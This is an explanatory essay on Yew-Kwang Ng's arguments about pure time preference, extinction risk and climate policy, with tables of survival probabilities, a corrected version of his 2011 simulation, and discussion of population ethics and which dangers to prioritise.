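Weitzman had reached declining rates by a different argument in 1998. If economists think 1% and 7% are equally likely to be the right constant rate, he would average the two discount factors rather than the two rates. The average is equivalent to a single rate of 3.6% over 10 years but only 1.7% over 100 years, because the discount factor at 7% is close to zero after a century and the average then depends almost entirely on the 1% case. In 2001, as Greaves recounts, he applied this method to the opinions of 2,160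 economists. Economists have since argued about when the method is valid, but most accept something like its conclusion.

Later surveys asked about pure time preference separately. In 2018, Moritz Drupp and colleagues published the answers of about 200 experts on discounting. The most common recommendation for ρ was zero, but the median was 0.5% and the mean was 1.1%. The median recommendation for r was 2%, much closer to Stern's rate than to Nordhaus's. In 2023, Frikk Nesje and colleagues found that philosophers and economists supported similar climate policies for different reasons. These surveys show that Ng's rate of zero is a mainstream position, though many experts reject it.

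Some governments have also adopted declining rates. Oxera's *A formula for success* (2020) describes the British Treasury's schedule, which began at 3.5% and fell for later years. Greaves gives the British rate for benefits 126 to 200 years away as 2%, and notes that a French report of 2005 recommended 2% for everything more than 30 years away. The British 3.5% consisted of 2% for growth (with η = 1), 1% for catastrophic risk and 0.5% for pure time preference. Guidance from 2008 told officials to test the effect of dropping the 0.5%, as Ng's view on ρ implies, when a project would make large, irreversible transfers between generations.

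In 2023 the Biden administration set a discount rate of 2% for most US regulatory analysis, with lower rates for the distant future. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a return to the 2003 guidance, which had used 3% and 7%.

### How likely is extinction?

Stern's δ of 0.1% is meant to cover only the chance that something other than climate change wipes out humanity. Ng proposes less than 0.01%. He argues mostly by working out what the yearly rates imply. The table gives the chance that humanity survives.

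| Years from now | h = 1% | h = 0.1% | h = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36.6% | 90.5% | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 36.8% | 90.5% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 0.005% | 36.8% |
| 100,000 | practically zero | practically zero | 0.005% |

Stern's rate implies a 9.5% chance of extinction within a century. A rate of 1% implies about 63%, which Ng calls ridiculous. Economists who use a δ of 1% or more must therefore be including some pure time preference or counting much more than extinction. The Treasury's 1% for catastrophic risk, for example, included events that would wipe out the returns on a project. Quiggin likewise counts any disaster so great that "all bets are off" for calculations about the future. Ng cannot use such a broad definition, because people who lived through the disaster would still have welfare, and so would their descendants.

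Ng has good evidence on the risk from nature. Vertebrate species last 2 to 4 million years on average, which corresponds to a yearly risk of 0.000025% to 0.00005%. His ceiling of 0.01% is at least 200 times higher. An asteroid a kilometre or more across hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years, and might not kill everyone. Humans have also survived for a long time, and at 0.01% a year, the chance of surviving even 300,000 years would be less than one in a trillion.

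But humanity's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because any observers will find that their own species has survived, even if the risk was high. Ng concedes in a footnote that this selection effect matters, but thinks the philosopher Nick Bostrom overstated it in saying that past success gives no ground for expecting future success. The evidence from other species largely avoids the problem, since people can study the fossils of animals that did die out.

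Neither kind of evidence helps much in estimating the risk from dangers that people have created. Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for about 80 years. The chance of surviving that long is 99% if the yearly risk of extinction is 0.01%, 92% if it is 0.1%, and 45% if it is 1%. We therefore can't tell from the record since 1945 whether Ng or Stern is closer to the truth. Ng acknowledges that modern technology may have raised the risk, but expects people to deal with the problem unless they insist on business as usual. He also points out that a nuclear war from which humanity recovered would not count as extinction. These are reasons for hope, but they don't establish that the yearly risk is at most 0.01%.

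The choice between 0.1% and 0.01% hardly matters for future goods, because the lower rate reduces r by only 0.09 percentage points. But it makes the weight on future welfare about 2.5 times as large after 1,000 years, and about 8,000 times as large after 10,000.

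## How the argument raises the value of the long-run future

Suppose that humanity's total welfare stays at W per year for as long as humanity survives. With a pure time preference of ρ and an annual extinction risk of h, the discounted total is W/(ρ + h). If h is 0.01%, which is Ng's ceiling, the future is worth 10,000 years of welfare at today's level when ρ is zero, but only about 66 years when ρ is 1.5%.

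Suppose a danger has a 1% chance of wiping out humanity this year and will then be gone. Removing it is worth 1% of the value of the future, which is 100 years of welfare if ρ is zero and about eight months if ρ is 1.5%. Two planners who agree about the danger and about how happy people will be, but use these different values of ρ, would therefore differ by a factor of 150 in how much they value removing it.

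### Total and marginal welfare

Analysts of climate policy usually take the risk of extinction as given. On that assumption, cutting emissions only moves consumption from one date to another, and a higher risk is a reason to cut less. Ng argues that the risk depends on policy. If cutting emissions makes extinction less likely, society has to compare the marginal utility of the consumption it gives up now with the total welfare of the people who might otherwise never live.

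Ng can accept a 5% discount rate on goods and still want stronger action than Stern did, because the growth term, ηg, lowers the value of an extra dollar to people in the future but not the value of their being alive. A high η even helps his case, since comfortable people lose little happiness when they consume less.

For example, suppose that cutting everyone's consumption by 10% lowers their welfare by 1%. Doing this for one year reduces humanity's welfare by a hundredth of a year's worth. With 10,000 years of expected welfare ahead, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million adds the same amount in expectation. At ρ = 1.5%, the same reduction would justify giving up only about 0.07% of a year's consumption.

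The comparison requires a zero point for welfare, but ordinary discounting does not. Adding the same amount to everyone's welfare wouldn't affect a choice between consumption now and consumption later, but it would make extinction a greater loss. Ng suggests estimating the ratio of total to marginal welfare from what people pay for safety (such as a ticket on a safer airline), what they say they would pay, or an assumed welfare function. He distrusts the first two methods, partly because evolution may have given people an excessive fear of death. Happiness surveys help with the third. Average scores are 7 or more out of 10 in most countries, including many poor ones, while extra income seems to add little.

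### Three climate policies

Ng's 2011 simulation compares business as usual with two levels of emission cuts. Each person's basic welfare is 1 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's, so it starts at zero and approaches a ceiling of 1 as consumption grows (the case η = 2). Rising population and better technology also increase total welfare by 1% a year in the first century, 0.1% in the second and 0.01% after that. The yearly extinction risk is 0.01% in the first century under every policy.

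| | Business as usual | Moderate cuts | Stronger cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption growth, first century | 2% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Consumption growth, second century | 1% | 1.52% | 1.6% |
| Yearly extinction risk, second century | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| Yearly extinction risk, later | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.03% |
| Expected welfare, as Ng reports it | 3,411.52 | 3,395.63 | 5,014.27 |
| Expected welfare, corrected | 9,625 | 9,609 | 14,428 |

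The moderate cuts change only the timing of consumption and make things slightly worse. The stronger cuts cost more in the first two centuries but raise the total by 47%, because they also reduce the risk of extinction.

Ng's formula mistakenly starts each period with a weight of one, as if humanity were certain to reach it and welfare had not grown in the meantime. The last row corrects this by carrying survival and growth forward. All the totals become much larger, but their ranking doesn't change, and the stronger cuts now raise the total by 50%.

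Ng's choice to set basic welfare today at zero is also odd, since he thinks most people are quite happy. It makes his conclusion look weaker than it should, because a higher starting level for everyone would make survival more valuable without changing the cost of cutting emissions.

In a second run, Ng assumes that welfare grows faster, at 1.5%, 0.15% and 0.02% in the three periods. His totals for this run are unreliable because they don't equal the sums of their parts, and because he reused the first run's figures for the last period of the first two policies. His formula gives about 5,083, 5,063 and 9,971 for the three policies, so the stronger cuts nearly double expected welfare rather than nearly tripling it, as his printed totals suggest.

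The size of the gain depends mostly on the assumption that cutting emissions lowers the risk permanently. If the stronger cuts lowered the risk only in the second century, the corrected total would be about 9,690, less than 1% better than business as usual. The cuts would still be worthwhile in that case, because even a reduction about a third of the size Ng assumes would cover their cost. If the reduction were permanent, about a hundredth of that size would be enough.

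### When more danger makes prevention less valuable

Ng compares the two kinds of investment to work on a house threatened by bushfires. As the threat grows, redecorating makes less sense and clearing the vegetation around the house makes more.

The second half of this comparison isn't always true. Ng found in *The importance of global extinction in climate change policy* (2016) that a higher probability of extinction can raise or lower the willingness to reduce it, because there is more risk to remove but whatever survives is less likely to last. Clearing the vegetation around a house this year achieves less if the house will probably burn down next year anyway.

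To illustrate both effects, suppose that other dangers carry a fixed extinction risk of 0.01% a year and that a policy would permanently halve the extra risk from climate change. If ρ is zero and welfare is constant, the expected value of the future, measured in years of that welfare, is one divided by the total annual risk.

| Yearly risk from climate change | Expected future without the policy | Expected future with it | Gain |
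|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 9,091 years | 9,524 years | 433 years |
| 0.01% | 5,000 years | 6,667 years | 1,667 years |
| 0.1% | 909 years | 1,667 years | 758 years |

Here, the gain from halving the climate risk is greatest when that risk is about 1.4 times the risk from everything else. Above that ratio, halving a larger climate risk gains less, because the remaining half still leaves humanity with a short future.

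In 2023, the philosopher David Thorstad made a related objection to the idea that a high risk of extinction makes prevention enormously valuable. Suppose people remove all risk for the next century, after which it returns to its old constant rate, h. They gain exactly 100 years of welfare, whether h is 0.01% or 1%, because their expected future a century from now will be the same as it is today. The gain is much larger only if the policy has lasting effects or later centuries are much safer than this one.

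Thorstad's objection applies to Ng, although Thorstad was not writing about him in particular. In the example that opened this section, removing a 1% risk gains 100 years, which is about what humanity would gain by eliminating every extinction risk for a century. That is a very large benefit, but a policy that removed only a hundredth of the century's risk would gain just one year.

In Ng's simulation, the risk of extinction rises, but he told Wiblin and Harris that this century and possibly the next are the critical ones. If that is right, preventing extinction now is worth far more. With a risk of 0.1% a year for a century and 0.001% a year afterwards, removing the first century's risk would add about 9,500 years of expected welfare.

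In the Oxford lecture, Ng suggests that the risk of extinction would fall once people had settled other planets, because a disaster on Earth would no longer kill everyone. He also considers an argument that the risk is high. The galaxy has billions of planets but we have seen no visitors, so perhaps civilizations usually die out soon after reaching our stage. Ng replies that the distances are so great that few civilizations could have reached us during our species' lifetime. This is not a strong reply, because the galaxy is billions of years old and visitors could have arrived long before humans existed.

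### Very large or infinite

In *Should we be very cautious or extremely cautious*, Ng (1991) asked what follows if humanity's expected welfare is infinite. Any reduction in the chance of extinction, however small, would then be infinitely valuable. Even someone who gave future people a millionth of the weight of people alive now would have to accept almost any sacrifice, because a millionth of infinity is still infinite. Society would have to be "extremely cautious" and refuse everything that might make extinction more likely. But Ng thinks the total is finite, even if genetic engineering greatly increases people's capacity for happiness, so being "very cautious" is enough.

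In 2009, Weitzman reached a similarly extreme result, which he called the dismal theorem. An extra unit of consumption is worth more and more as people approach destitution. If the probability of ever-worse collapses falls too slowly to make up for this, the expected value of guaranteeing people a little more consumption in the future is infinite, so society should be willing to give up everything it has now to provide that guarantee.

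Ng answers that if total welfare is finite, no extra unit of consumption can be worth infinitely much. He argues that people's capacity for suffering has limits and that suicide is possible if life becomes unbearable. People today also need to consume enough to stay alive, or there will be no later generations. These are good objections to letting marginal utility rise without limit. But the welfare function in Ng's own simulation has this feature, since 1 − 1/c falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. This doesn't cause a problem in the simulation only because consumption never falls.

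A finite total may still justify an enormous sacrifice. When Wiblin asked why society shouldn't spend almost everything on preventing extinction, Ng told him and Harris that people have no moral obligation to live at bare survival, because expected welfare is not infinite. This answer is not enough, because if 100 years of welfare are at stake, living at that level for a few years could easily pass his test. A better answer is that extra spending eventually does little to reduce the risk, while each further cut in consumption hurts more. Ng's 1989 position on partiality also lets people decline some of the sacrifice, but only because the total is finite.

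Estimates of how many future lives are at stake differ widely. A population of eight billion, living 80 years each, would add up to a trillion lives over ten thousand years. The lecture cites Carl Sagan's estimate of 500 trillion and Bostrom's of ten thousand trillion. Those totals require a much safer or more crowded future than this example assumes.

### Whether more lives are better

A planner who sets ρ at zero gives a future person's happiness full weight if that person exists. It doesn't follow that it is good for the person to exist. Someone who cares only about people who will live anyway could accept Ng's whole argument against pure time preference and still see extinction mainly as the loss of the remaining lives of people now alive. If those people have 40 years left on average, removing a 1% risk of extinction is worth about five months of life to each of them.

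Ng rejects this view. He accepts the Mere Addition Principle, which says that adding happy people is good if it makes nobody else worse off. Maximizing total welfare leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller, very happy one. Ng doesn't find this repugnant as a judgment about which outcome is better.

Ng also claims that the case for preventing extinction still holds if one maximizes average welfare instead. This is true of his simulation, which could add up each year's average welfare and still count every further year as a gain. But for someone who averages over everyone who ever lives, extinction is bad only if later people would have been happier than the average so far.

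In 2020, Aurélie Méjean and colleagues published a climate model in which policy affects the probability of extinction, as Ng had proposed. They ranked policies with a family of rules that Ng had discussed in 1989, which give extra people less weight than total utilitarianism does but more than average utilitarianism does. A stronger preference for large populations favoured the most ambitious climate policy. Low aversion to inequality usually did too, because the people making the sacrifice are poorer than their descendants. These results support Ng's claim that the risk of extinction can determine which climate policy is best, but they show that population ethics makes more difference than his remarks suggest.

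Future lives must also be worth living. Ng relies on the high scores in happiness surveys, but a score of 7 out of 10 doesn't show how far someone is above the point where life stops being good for them. He expects brain stimulation and genetic engineering to make people much happier. In 1954, experimenters found that rats returned to where they had received electrical stimulation in parts of the brain, and Ng thinks people would not tire of this kind of pleasure as they do of food. He expects even more from genetic engineering because genes appear to have a large effect on how happy a person usually is. In the lecture, however, he warns that new technology may also make early extinction more likely, so it could raise or lower expected welfare overall.

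Ng also counts animals' welfare, and he thinks most wild animals experience more suffering than enjoyment. If W included all of them, it could be negative, and a longer future would then be worse unless their lives improved. Ng argues that animals' best hope is for humans to become richer, more scientifically advanced and more ethical. This gives him another reason to want humanity to survive, but it depends on a prediction about how people will use their power.

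### Which dangers to reduce

In 2018, Ng put climate change first. He grants that imminent extinction is very unlikely even under business as usual, but points out that melting ice, forest fires and methane from the ocean floor could all speed up warming, and that large parts of the world could become too hot for people to live in. Cutting emissions would also have other benefits, such as reducing air pollution, even if the risk of extinction were negligible.

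This is in tension with his low estimate of h, which counts only disasters that kill everyone. A planet with large uninhabitable regions could still support many people, but his simulation assumes that business as usual will raise the yearly risk to 0.04%, four times his upper limit.

Ng gave artificial intelligence lower priority. He thought AI might be unable to want anything until it had feelings, which he expected to take at least many centuries. He also would not have opposed AI replacing humanity if that meant more welfare overall. In *Could artificial intelligence have consciousness?* (2023), he argued, partly from parapsychology, that conscious machines may be impossible. AI systems have since learned to write complex software and prove new theorems, though nobody has shown that they feel anything, so a lack of feelings now seems a poor reason to expect little danger from them. In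 a speech that the Australian Treasury (2026) published in May, the politician and economist Andrew Leigh urged economists to study extinction risk, with superintelligence and bioterrorism as his main examples.

For any of these dangers, the value of acting depends on how much the action lowers the risk. Ng often says that most people would change flights if there were a 1% chance of a bomb on the plane. But changing flights is easy and removes the danger completely, whereas a country that cuts its emissions may find that other countries increase theirs, or that the warming was never going to kill everyone. With 10,000 years of welfare at stake, even a small chance of success can justify a large effort. But a government can't tell from this argument whether its next billion dollars would do more good if spent on cutting emissions, preventing nuclear war or detecting new diseases.
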